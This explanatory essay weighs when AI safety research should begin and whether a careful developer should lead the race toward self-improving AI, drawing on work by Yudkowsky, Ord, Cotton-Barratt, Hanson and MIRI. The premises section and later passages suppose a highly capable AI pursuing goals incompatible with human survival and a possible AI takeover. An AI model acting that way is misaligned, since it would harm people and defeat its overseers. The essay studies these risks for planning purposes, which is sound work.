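# When to start AI safety research and whether a careful project should lead the race to self-improving AI

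## The two decisions and the argument behind them

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Anyone who funds, directs or regulates it faces two decisions. The first is whether to begin basic research long before the systems in question exist or wait until researchers can examine them. The second is whether a developer that takes safety seriously should try to stay ahead of less careful rivals, especially once AI systems start to build better AI systems. An influential argument for starting early and for wanting a careful developer in the lead took shape in the 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

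A funder who starts safety research too early may pay for theory that fits no system anyone builds, while one who starts too late may find the theory half finished when developers need it. A careful developer that races to build self-improving AI may speed up the development it fears, but holding back may leave the work to people who worry less about the risks.

### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The institute's older term, "Friendly AI", meant something stricter, an AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. Foundational research is work on the basic concepts and theory of a problem before anyone knows what form the final systems will take. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. It overlaps with safety research, since a method that gets a system to follow instructions better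 also makes it a more useful product. A careful project is a developer that would give up speed for safety more readily than its rivals would, though it may still not be careful enough.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He added in a subordinate clause that the machine would have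 to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and most of the later argument is about that condition.

### The premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, made the case at length in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he had drafted by August 2006. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) condenses much of it into a few pages. Together the two texts contain eight premises, some about time, some about competition, and two about both.

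1. (Both) Once AI systems can do AI research about as well as people can, they may become far more capable than people before researchers and policymakers can develop adequate safety measures.
2. (Both) A very capable system is dangerous unless its developers have given it goals compatible with human survival. It would not have to be malicious. People need scarce resources to live, and the system may have other uses for them.
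3. (Time) Nobody can say when such systems will arrive, and nobody can rule out the next few decades.
4. (Time) The knowledge that would make them safe takes years to develop, and developers cannot bolt it on to a finished design.
5. (Time) Today's effort should go to work whose benefits compound.
6. (Competition) AI offers such large benefits and competitive advantages that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce.
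7. (Competition) The winner of an arms race might be whichever competitor trades away the most safety for speed.
8. (Competition) If the first system to cross some threshold of ability settles the outcome for everyone, somebody must get that system right on the first try, before anyone else builds one to a lower standard.

The premises about time support starting research now, and those about competition support caring a great deal about who builds self-improving AI first. Concluding that a careful project should therefore enter the race takes a further step, and the two texts differ on it. In the chapter, Yudkowsky's working strategy was that the first AI must be Friendly. The 2010 paper aimed to promote Friendly AI and to seed research that others would carry out. It mentioned the arms race as something that better methods of international cooperation might avoid, and did not present a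 plan to win it.

### How well the premises hold up

Both halves depend on the claim about speed. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite and uranium layer by layer. The reaction fades while each fission sets off, on average, fewer than one further fission. Once that average passes one, the reaction sustains itself and grows, even though the physicists are still adding material at the same steady pace.

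Suppose each AI improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. One initial improvement then produces about 1,667 in all (1 divided by 0.0006), and the process stops. If the figure is instead 1.0006, roughly a tenth of one percent higher, the expected number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,156 rounds, without limit. So a small, smooth change in the inputs can produce a completely different result.

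The result need not come quickly. If each round takes a minute, 1,156 rounds take about 19 hours. If each round takes a day because the improvement needs an experiment, they take more than three years. The example also holds the figure fixed, though it might well fall. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that the easiest improvements may come first, so that returns diminish. They still had reasons to expect a fast pace. They thought software was the bottleneck, so by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also thought humans might be the least intelligent species able to produce a technological civilization, which would leave plenty of room for greater intelligence. These are decent reasons to take a rapid takeoff seriously, but they weren't based on measurements, because in 2010 there was nothing to measure.

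The claim that safety takes years rests partly on the standard the institute had in mind. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might well have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones, though nobody could have learned that way that it would beat Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for a similarly strong guarantee about what an advanced AI is trying to do, even where nobody can predict how its efforts turn out. The guarantee would have to survive self-modification, since a system might make a million successive changes to its own code and none of them could be catastrophic.

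If each of a million changes independently carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all safely is only about 37 percent. To raise that to 99.9 percent, the risk per change must fall to one in a billion. Nobody can establish a failure rate that low by trial and observation, which is why the institute wanted theory. The picture of a program editing its own source code is dated, because developers now train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behavior by hand. But the worry about small errors accumulating applies equally to a series of models in which each helps train the next.

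Training researchers also takes time. Yudkowsky cited the "ten-year rule", a finding that people in fields from mathematics to tennis need at least ten years of effort before they do outstanding work. Even Mozart, who was composing as a small child, did not write outstanding symphonies until he was about 17. *Why AI Safety?*, MIRI's later overview of its reasoning, puts the possible wait for smarter-than-human AI at 15 to 150 years. Someone who begins training today has five years left for the actual work if the wait is 15 years, though there is no hurry if it is 150. Ten years is probably an upper figure for most of the field, since the rule describes outstanding performers and many people do useful research with less experience. MIRI also argued against waiting because progress will probably accelerate as AI nears human ability, which would leave researchers little time to change direction.

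One objection to starting early is that researchers who study systems nobody has built will fail, or will produce something worse than nothing. Yudkowsky, who argued most forcefully for starting early, took this worry seriously. He wrote that if a large foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI tomorrow, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the likely result would be a mess of false solutions. He wanted multi-year grants for young researchers who had come to the problem of their own accord, not a Manhattan Project. Funders can easily miss that he supported starting early but opposed spending heavily early.

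The 2010 authors made a related concession: it will become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI gets closer. Taken alone, that favors waiting. The premise about compounding is their answer to it, because some work is worth more the sooner it is done, as later work builds on it. They proposed four programs:

- theory of systems that modify themselves and keep their goals
- study of brain emulation (running a copy of a particular human brain on a computer) as a possible safer route
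- models of AI risk and AI growth, to steer scientists and funders
- better institutions, including forecasting methods and international cooperation

The list illustrates what they had in mind but gives no method for deciding how much to do now and how much later. The philosopher Toby Ord supplied one a few years afterward.

Both texts gave much less support to the premises about competition. Yudkowsky and colleagues spent one sentence on the difficulty of enforcing a treaty. In the chapter, Yudkowsky had explained why he expected controls to fail. A state can watch for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but AI is made with computers, which are everywhere. He thought the world lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, and inspectors can't count knowledge. His claim that there is nothing to inspect is much weaker now, because the leading developers train their models in enormous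 data centers full of specialized chips, the kind of large, visible installation he said did not exist for AI. A treaty might still fail because governments want the benefits too much, or because better methods let people do the same work with fewer chips.

The claim about who wins a race is even less developed. Citing a 2009 conference paper by Carl Shulman, the 2010 paper says in part of one sentence that the least careful competitor "might" win. It gives no indication of how likely this is, or of how much caution would decline during the race.

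Yudkowsky developed the idea that the first system could decide everything. He compared strategies that need most people to cooperate with strategies that one group can carry out alone. The cooperative kind works only if a lone defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. Where that holds, researchers can copy each other's successes, the law can penalize the careless, and it is enough for most AI systems to be safe. If one system can race ahead of all the others, a safe majority is no protection, and the outcome depends on the competence of whoever is first. He added that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing the politics of the whole world. He thought sharp jumps in ability were more likely, but insisted that a strategy must not leave the world worse off if no jump comes. That condition matters because, if AI turns out to improve slowly, years of safety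 research do little damage, while a race that a careful project has helped to speed up might do a lot.

### Taking one half without the other

MIRI itself accepted the argument about time without concluding that a careful project should lead the race. In its overview, the institute called for early alignment research, provided that researchers could find relevant problems to study. It hoped that the research community would coordinate more closely to discourage a race once advanced systems came into clearer view.

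Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, went further. Dai, who had argued against the institute's plan years earlier, accepts that the danger is real but rejects the plan for a small group to build Friendly AI first. In the discussion that followed, he argued that a small team working fast and in secret cannot trust its own checking. Cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole research community to attack, yet some systems with such proofs turned out years later to be insecure because an assumption in the proof was wrong. One participant replied that nobody should build such AI, but that if somebody is going to do it anyway, a group that really knows how to align it might be right to build it first. They could disagree about this without settling when research should start.

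The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone may think that research on systems that don't exist yet is mostly wasted and still want a careful developer in front, because a lead gives that developer time to study real systems before rivals catch up. Suppose that making a new system safe takes three years of work once it exists, and that the careful project is two years ahead. The one-year gap would close if early research cut that work to two years or if the lead grew to three. Early research and a lead can therefore partly substitute for each other, so a funder who doubts one has more reason to consider the other seriously.

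The two decisions are partly connected, though. A developer with no rivals and no impatient investors could leave its system switched off until the safety work was done, so starting that work late would only cause a delay. Much of the urgency in the argument about time comes from the expectation that some developer will not wait.

Good and Yudkowsky both wrote about a threshold that was still in the future. In December 2026, AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, and outside evaluators have begun to estimate how much this speeds up the work. People therefore have to make both decisions while the process predicted in the argument is under way. A researcher who starts training now and needs the full ten years will be ready in 2036. But safety researchers can now run experiments on highly capable systems, which nobody could do in 2006, and can use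 those systems to work on the safety problems themselves. A careful project that wants to be ahead when AI begins to build AI has no time left to prepare. If it isn't already near the front, it has to catch up with companies whose own models are helping with their research.

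## How to work out when research must begin

The latest safe starting date for research is the date when developers will need the result, minus the time the work takes. If a safety method needs eleven years of research and developers will need it at the start of 2038, someone has to begin by January 2027. Nobody knows either number. Experts disagree by decades about when very capable AI will arrive, and hardly anyone has tried to measure how long safety research takes. A funder or research director can still plan by first separating the work that benefits from an early start from the work that is better started later, then estimating how much of the research has to happen in sequence, and only then considering the possible arrival dates.

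### Which work gains from an early start

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes five ways the value of work depends on when people do it. Only one, nearsightedness, favors waiting, because a distant problem is hard to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn afterward that she picked the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that later tools would have made it much easier. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more if she had done those ten years of work later.

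Four effects pull the other way:

- Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction. The sooner it turns, the more years of work benefit.
- Self-improvement means building lasting abilities, such as a researcher's training or an organization's capacity to survive.
- Growth means turning labor now into more labor later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could yield a hundred hours of later work, at least until the easily persuaded had all joined.
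- Serial depth is the number and length of the stages that people must finish one after another. Builders can't start the second story of a skyscraper until the first is up.

He also found it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later, and that labor spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. Together, these guesses imply that an hour spent on growth or direction in 2014 could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent on specific research. So he advised people to spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to concentrate on specific risks in the decades after that.

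He did allow for some early research on the problem itself, but he valued it for its side effects. It might show whether the risk was credible, give the subject enough standing to attract academics, or sustain a movement that would otherwise have only abstractions to discuss.

The direction of the nearsightedness effect is easier to believe than its size, because the figure of a tenth is one philosopher's guess. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later planned to make a better estimate from historical predictions about how people would deal with coming challenges. Growing the movement has limits too, since somebody eventually has to do the research. Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse, which is similar to Yudkowsky's worry about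 a thousand scientists rewriting their grant proposals.

Ord's advice dates from 2014, when he expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk from AI. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gave his own median as 2038 for a somewhat different threshold, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two medians are only two years apart, but the time remaining has fallen from 26 years to 12. The decade he set aside mainly for preparation ended in 2024, so on his own schedule direct research should already be taking a larger share of the effort.

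### How much of the work has to happen in sequence

Ord wrote that serial depth was "the factor that I am least certain of" among the five effects. He accepted that nobody should save research labor for the final year, because too many people would then have to work at once and each would get less done. But he couldn't say how many years ahead the work had to start. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

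If researchers could divide all the work among themselves, a funder could wait until the problem was obvious and then hire many people. The case for starting foundational research decades ahead is much stronger if more money can't make up for a late start.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and does not come from Ord, makes the point:

T = S + P/N

T is the number of years until the work is finished. S is the number of years of work that must be done in sequence, P is the researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves, and N is the number of researchers. Suppose P is 60. The table gives the finishing time for two values of S, and the latest start date if developers need the result in January 2038.

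| Researchers | Years needed if S = 10 | Latest start | Years needed if S = 2 | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | January 2022 | 8 | January 2030 |
| 60 | 11 | January 2027 | 3 | January 2035 |
| 600 | 10.1 | November 2027 | 2.1 | November 2035 |

With S at 10, increasing the team from 10 researchers to 60 saves five years, but increasing it from 60 to 600 saves less than eleven months, and no budget gets the total below ten years. With S at 2, which is nearer to the business examples, a team of 60 can safely wait until 2035 to start. Two people who agree on the arrival date, the size of the job and the number of researchers available could therefore still disagree by eight years about when to start, if one sets S at 10 and the other at 2.

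The formula also helps funders with a choice they often face, between starting now with few people and waiting to recruit more. If S is again 10, ten people who start in January 2027 finish in 2043, while 60 people who start three years later finish in 2041. The funder can finish even sooner by combining the two. If ten people begin the sequential part in January 2027 and 50 more join by the time the work becomes divisible, the whole job finishes in 2038. That fits Yudkowsky's position of starting early without spending heavily early.

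The formula makes the simplifying assumption that nobody can begin the divisible work until the sequential work is done. If the two overlap, the job takes less time, though never less than S.

To estimate S, a research director can list the results the finished method would need, mark which ones depend on others, and add up how long each step in the longest chain would take with unlimited staff. Training people is often a long step, since ten beginners don't learn ten times as fast as one. Theory that needs new concepts probably has long steps too, because researchers often can't state the next question until they have understood the last answer. Cataloguing how existing systems behave is much easier to split up, because a hundred people can test a hundred systems at the same time.

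Adding researchers can't remove the need to do some steps in order. The economist Phil Trammell explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research is constrained in the same way. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, and large numbers of researchers help only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

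Trammell writes about research that makes AI more capable, but much of what he says should also apply to safety research, because safety researchers also train models and wait for experiments. He says people have barely studied how large the limit is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work. Funders would learn more about S from running this test on a safety problem than from further argument. AI researchers may also shorten S, though planners shouldn't assume they will shorten it as much as they shorten P.

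### What an uncertain arrival date does to the answer

The table treats 2038 as a fixed date. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered a date that could fall almost anywhere and concluded that this uncertainty favors more early work than Ord's advice suggested.

He starts from the fact that we know very little about how hard the problem is. If it might take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand, then going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is about as likely to solve it as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the effort, and the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/R, where R is the total work done before the AI arrives. If AI comes soon, R is small and each researcher-year counts for more. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in 2030, while many others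 will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives in 2060.

To see how strong this is, suppose, with invented numbers, that the field will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work if AI comes soon and 10,000 if it comes late. If a researcher-year is worth 1 in the late case, it is then worth 10 in the soon case. Work done now keeps its full value if AI comes soon, but if AI comes late, nearsightedness cuts that value to a tenth, which is Ord's guess. Work done later is worth nothing if AI comes soon.

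If "soon" has a 20 percent chance, a researcher-year now is worth 0.2 × 10 plus 0.8 × 0.1, or 2.08, and a researcher-year later is worth 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. Early work is then worth 2.6 times as much. If the chance is only 2 percent, early work is worth about 0.3 and later work 0.98, so early work is worth less than a third as much. The two are equal when the chance is about 8 percent.

The size of the nearsightedness discount hardly affects that break-even point. Even if early work were completely useless in the late case, the break-even chance would rise only from 8 percent to 9 percent. The amount of work other people will do matters much more. If the late field does only three times as much work as the early one, instead of ten times, the break-even chance is 23 percent. A funder who wants to improve on these guesses should therefore study how fast the field will grow before debating the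 size of the discount.

The calculation assumes that work done now will be finished in time if AI comes soon, which is a weak assumption for foundational research. A program that needs ten years of sequential work does no good if AI arrives in five, however neglected the problem is. The argument from small R therefore supports short projects that could help with systems much like today's. Long theoretical programs help only if AI comes late, and in that case the nearsightedness discount applies in full. The reason to start them now has to be that nobody can compress them later, which again depends on S.

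Cotton-Barratt used only a handful of real estimates to compare the value of a little extra work on the "soon" and "later" cases. He defined "soon" as within 20 years (by 2035) and "later" as the five decades after that. He multiplied three ratios: how likely "soon" is relative to "later", how relevant work done now is to the soon case relative to the later one, and how much total work the later problem will receive relative to the earlier one. The median answers from researchers at his institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so he estimated that extra work on the soon case was roughly three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

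Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. His second assumes the opposite, that effort grows exponentially from earlier effort, so 1 percent more work today means 1 percent more at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. With a median of 3 for the ratio between those amounts, the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 50 percent more valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

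Neither figure is very reliable. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each ratio and about 150 with the highest. He acknowledged that using someone else's estimates might reverse the conclusion. A fairly modest conclusion still holds, which is that an early arrival can deserve as much attention as a late one even if it is much less likely.

He also said people might neglect it because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 percent chance of happening will look foolish 99 times out of 100, even if preparing was the right decision.

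In 2015 he could write that almost everyone thought a late arrival much more likely. Fewer people would say so now, but people still disagree about the timing. Ord thinks we should plan for a broad range of dates instead of picking a side. His 80 percent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, has an interval that runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord compares officials who choose whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

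A broad range of possible dates for transformative AI reduces the value of long projects less than people tend to assume. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80 percent of the value it would have had if time were no issue. He reasons similarly about founding a field, finishing a PhD and foundational research. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time.

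His figures also give a rough estimate of how much delay reduces a project's chance of being in time. If 20 percent of the probability falls before 2031 and 50 percent before 2038, then 30 percentage points fall in the seven years between, or a little over four points a year. For a project that would finish in that period, each year of delay therefore lowers the chance of being in time by about four points. The relative loss is about 5 percent a year at the start of the period and nearly 9 percent at the end.

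Waiting also has a benefit, because researchers may understand a problem better as it gets closer. Suppose research done 25 to 35 years before a problem arrives really is worth a tenth of the same research done close to it, and that its value rises at a steady percentage rate in between. Each year of waiting then makes the work 7 to 10 percent more valuable. This gain roughly cancels the loss, so it hardly matters whether a single self-contained project starts this year or next. But neither number accounts for how few people work on the problem now, or for other projects that can't begin until this one is done. Researchers also learn which questions matter partly by working on them, so a field in which everybody waits will learn more slowly.

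The answer also depends on whether someone is doing the research or funding it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought thinks effort to reduce the risk of an AI takeover achieves the most if full automation is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately have the most effect at the short end of that range, while funders have the most effect at the long end, because nobody can train enough people in a year or two to use tens of billions of dollars well.

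In the note, Forethought also considers how good the future would be if the takeover never happened, which Cotton-Barratt's comparison left out. It estimates that this future would be 30 to 50 percent better with a 2035 arrival than with a 2027 one, mainly because a sudden arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. On that view, and setting aside how likely each date is, a researcher should prefer to prepare for 2027 only if she could reduce the takeover risk by at least 30 to 50 percent more than she could for 2035. Many readers will reject the estimate's judgments about geopolitics and morality, but anyone comparing the dates has to assume something about how good each future would be, even if only that they are equally good.

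A funder doesn't have to settle on one date. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Wiblin's interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ord said he preferred that people specialize, so that somebody is working on each plausible period but each person needn't hedge across all of them. He conceded that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value because AI could arrive first. He thought it could still be worth doing if it would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative.

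### Whether to wait for a warning

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should usually wait until a problem appears in substantial form before they try to deal with it, unless they have an argument that this case is an exception. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives two reasons to wait. People have usually controlled past systems by knowing their details, and money invested now will pay for far more analysis later.

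Hanson assumes that AI will advance and spread much as earlier technologies did. If one system can suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, people may not see the problem in time to respond. The argument for investing money now and spending it later also assumes that the money won't be lost. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) named the FTX Foundation as one of the philanthropic organizations that needed to decide how fast to spend. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation went bankrupt the following month. Much of the detail that Hanson wanted to wait for now exists, so someone who found his case convincing in 2019 has less reason to wait today.

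Anyone who delays research also needs a way to know when to stop waiting. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no such signal will come. As Grace (2021) restates his claim, no future development will make the danger so clear that everyone knows that everyone else knows it is acceptable to be alarmed. Yudkowsky had in mind a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. Since smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, Yudkowsky concluded that an alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without embarrassment.

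Yudkowsky's historical examples concern people who were working on the technology themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran the Chicago reactor. People outside the leading project know less than these men did, and they tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with their present tools. At one conference, he asked a panel of prominent AI researchers who thought advanced AI was very far off to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

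Two anecdotes show that experts can be badly wrong just before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, and plenty of experts have expected breakthroughs too soon. Katja Grace's reply is a stronger objection to the practical conclusion. Evidence and social permission can both build up gradually, and she argued that people came to take climate change, the ozone hole and the risks of genetic engineering seriously without any single moment of alarm.

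Later events partly support both views. Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, and many people began working on AI safety without an alarm to prompt them. But informed people still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence already exists. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems qualify, while Ord thinks the bar should be somewhat higher. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us.

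A funder who wants to wait should therefore write down in advance what will trigger the start of research. Yudkowsky suggested asking anyone who says "later" for a schedule that states what work will be done, when it will start, and how long before the AI arrives that will be. The formula gives a rough schedule. If S is 2 and 60 trained people will be available, starting when the median forecast puts the AI four years away leaves a year to spare. If S is 10, the same trigger is six years too late, even with unlimited staff.

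Someone who expects a warning shouldn't necessarily spend less now. Cook and Corlouer modeled a funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers. They found that the funder should spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital each year, while actual spending was at most 3 percent. If safety was hard, the best rate was 35 percent when AI was likely to arrive around 2030, and 5 percent when it was likely to arrive around 2050. A warning that left six months for last-minute spending raised the funder's chance of success by 36 percent relative to having no warning, and a year's warning raised it by 56 percent. The prospect of a warning also increased the best rate of spending beforehand, which they had not expected. Cook and Corlouer guessed the model's inputs, which affect these results, and urged readers to substitute their own. Also, a year of last-minute spending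 can only buy work that can be divided among people.

### Signs that the work began too early or too late

Research has probably started too early if the people doing it can't name a result that would change what they, or a developer, would do next. Another bad sign is work that depends on a particular design for AI systems when developers keep changing the design. If mainstream researchers regularly arrive at the same results for their own reasons, or new tools make it possible to do three years of work in three weeks, the field is wasting much of its effort because it can't see far enough ahead. A funder doesn't have to stop the research, but can keep a small group on the questions that would still matter if the design changed and move the rest of the money to training, or to finding out which problems matter.

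The clearest sign of a late start is that adding staff no longer brings the finishing date closer. In the table, the director with 600 researchers and ten years of work that must be done in sequence has this problem. Separate teams may also be waiting for an answer to the same question, or working from a provisional answer that none of them trusts. Worse, developers may start to rely on a method while its inventors are still checking whether it works.

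Unspent money is harder to interpret. It came too early if the field has trained researchers but few good questions. If the field has good questions but nobody trained to answer them, the training started too late.

A project that AI overtakes after three years may still have been a good bet when it began, and so may one that prepared for an early arrival that never came. According to Wiblin, Ord says that feeling like a "chump", which people dread, doesn't show that the decision was wrong in expectation. A better check than the outcome is to estimate S again each year. If a team has worked for three years and the longest chain of unfinished stages still looks ten years long, the original estimate was too low, and the project started later than anyone thought.

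## How to choose problems before the systems exist

Ord's guess that early research had less than a tenth of the value of later research covered specific research as a whole. Research on some problems should lose much less value by being done early. A funder who can identify those problems has less reason to wait, but she has to do so without seeing the systems the research will apply to.

### Three tests for an early problem

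Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out MIRI's first research agenda and explained how they had chosen its six topics. They accepted that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system can't begin until somebody has a working design for one. Before then, researchers can still work out exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve. Explaining why a particular system solves it has to wait. Within that limit they looked for problems with three properties:

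- Tractable problems are concrete enough for someone to make progress immediately.
- Uncrowded problems have few people working on them, and ordinary AI research may not solve them along the way. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) was crucial, but left it out because a lively community already studied it.
- Focused problems help people design aligned AI in particular, more than they help people design capable AI.

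They also left out anything that people could safely hand over to AI systems later.

Few people may work on a problem because it is hopeless or doesn't matter, so a funder should ask why it is neglected. It is reassuring if the reason is that companies can't sell the answer, but worrying if several good people tried and gave up.

Focus depends on how much a result speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. A result can help safety research a great deal and still do harm if it speeds up capabilities research more. Suppose developers will have dangerous AI in January 2038 and a way to align it in January 2040. A result that saves 18 months of safety work and brings the AI forward by six months cuts the gap from 24 months to 12. A result that saves 24 months of safety work but brings the AI forward by 30 months widens the gap to 30 months, even though it helps safety research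 more than the first result does.

Soares and Fallenstein admitted that progress on their topics might make intelligent systems of any kind easier to build, but they expected alignment to benefit more. In the first version of their agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they wrote that the work would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design. They changed this to "markedly easier" in the later version, but they had no way to measure how much easier it would be.

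### A worked case: trusting a smarter successor

One of the six topics directly concerns recursive self-improvement. An AI system, the parent, is about to build a successor more intelligent than itself, and much of what happens afterward depends on whether the parent has judged the successor correctly.

The parent can't work out what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind greater than their own. The parent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms.

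Mathematical proof is one way to do that, and engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Suppose the parent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but finds proofs much faster. The obvious argument for building it has three steps:

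1. The successor takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. The parent can confirm this by reading the successor's code.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

Most people would accept this at once. The parent can't, because its own rule obliges it to prove each step in T, and it cannot prove step 2. The obstacle is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts it, no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. (The exception is a theory that is already inconsistent, which proves everything.) The theorem rules out step 2 as follows:

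1. Suppose the parent could prove in T that whatever T proves is true.
2. It could then apply this to the false statement 0 = 1, and would have a proof in T that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1.
3. T also proves that 0 does not equal 1.
4. Putting these together, the parent could prove in T that T never proves 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one, so the parent would have proved in T that T is consistent.
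5. By Gödel's theorem, this can happen only if T is inconsistent. In that case T also "proves" that every disastrous action is safe, and its proofs are worthless.

The parent can't solve this problem by trusting only what T proves about safety, either. In a related theorem, the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that T proves anyway. So before the parent could trust the successor's proofs about every action open to it, T would have to prove that all those actions are safe, including the disastrous ones. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle, and *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* gives a less technical account of the paper that introduced it.

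The easiest repair is to give the parent a stronger theory, consisting of T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. The parent can then approve a successor that uses T, but each successor can approve only a system with a weaker theory than its own. A parent with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the theory before it proves is true, can start a chain of ten approved successors. Its designers could begin with a million axioms, but every system would still have to be logically weaker than its parent, which is odd for a process meant to produce smarter systems.

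The problem does well on all three tests. Researchers can start with a toy model and some logic, and Soares and Fallenstein could already point to partial solutions. Few other people were working on it. It also looks focused, because a developer who cares only about capability doesn't need a proof and can instead build ten successors, test them and keep the best.

The link to real systems is weaker. Fallenstein and Soares conceded in the abstract of a longer treatment, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They used proofs because they had no better formal model of abstract reasoning. They were therefore betting that the difficulty comes from one mind having to judge a smarter one, and would remain if the mathematics changed.

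### Why idealized theory might help in practice

Soares and Fallenstein defended this kind of work with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Poe argued that no real machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position in the way that each step of a calculation follows from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could, in principle, play chess. It would lay out a tree of every possible move and reply, down to the end of every possible game, and then work backward to find the best move.

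No computer can search the full game tree. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are 810,000 lines of play four turns ahead and about 10^118 in a game of 80 turns. Practical programs take shortcuts, such as searching a few turns ahead and then estimating who is winning. But a programmer who knows the ideal can say what a shortcut gives up. If the search stops after eight turns, the program may miss a checkmate on the ninth. A programmer without the idea of the tree could only judge the program by watching it play. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Shannon gave computer chess.

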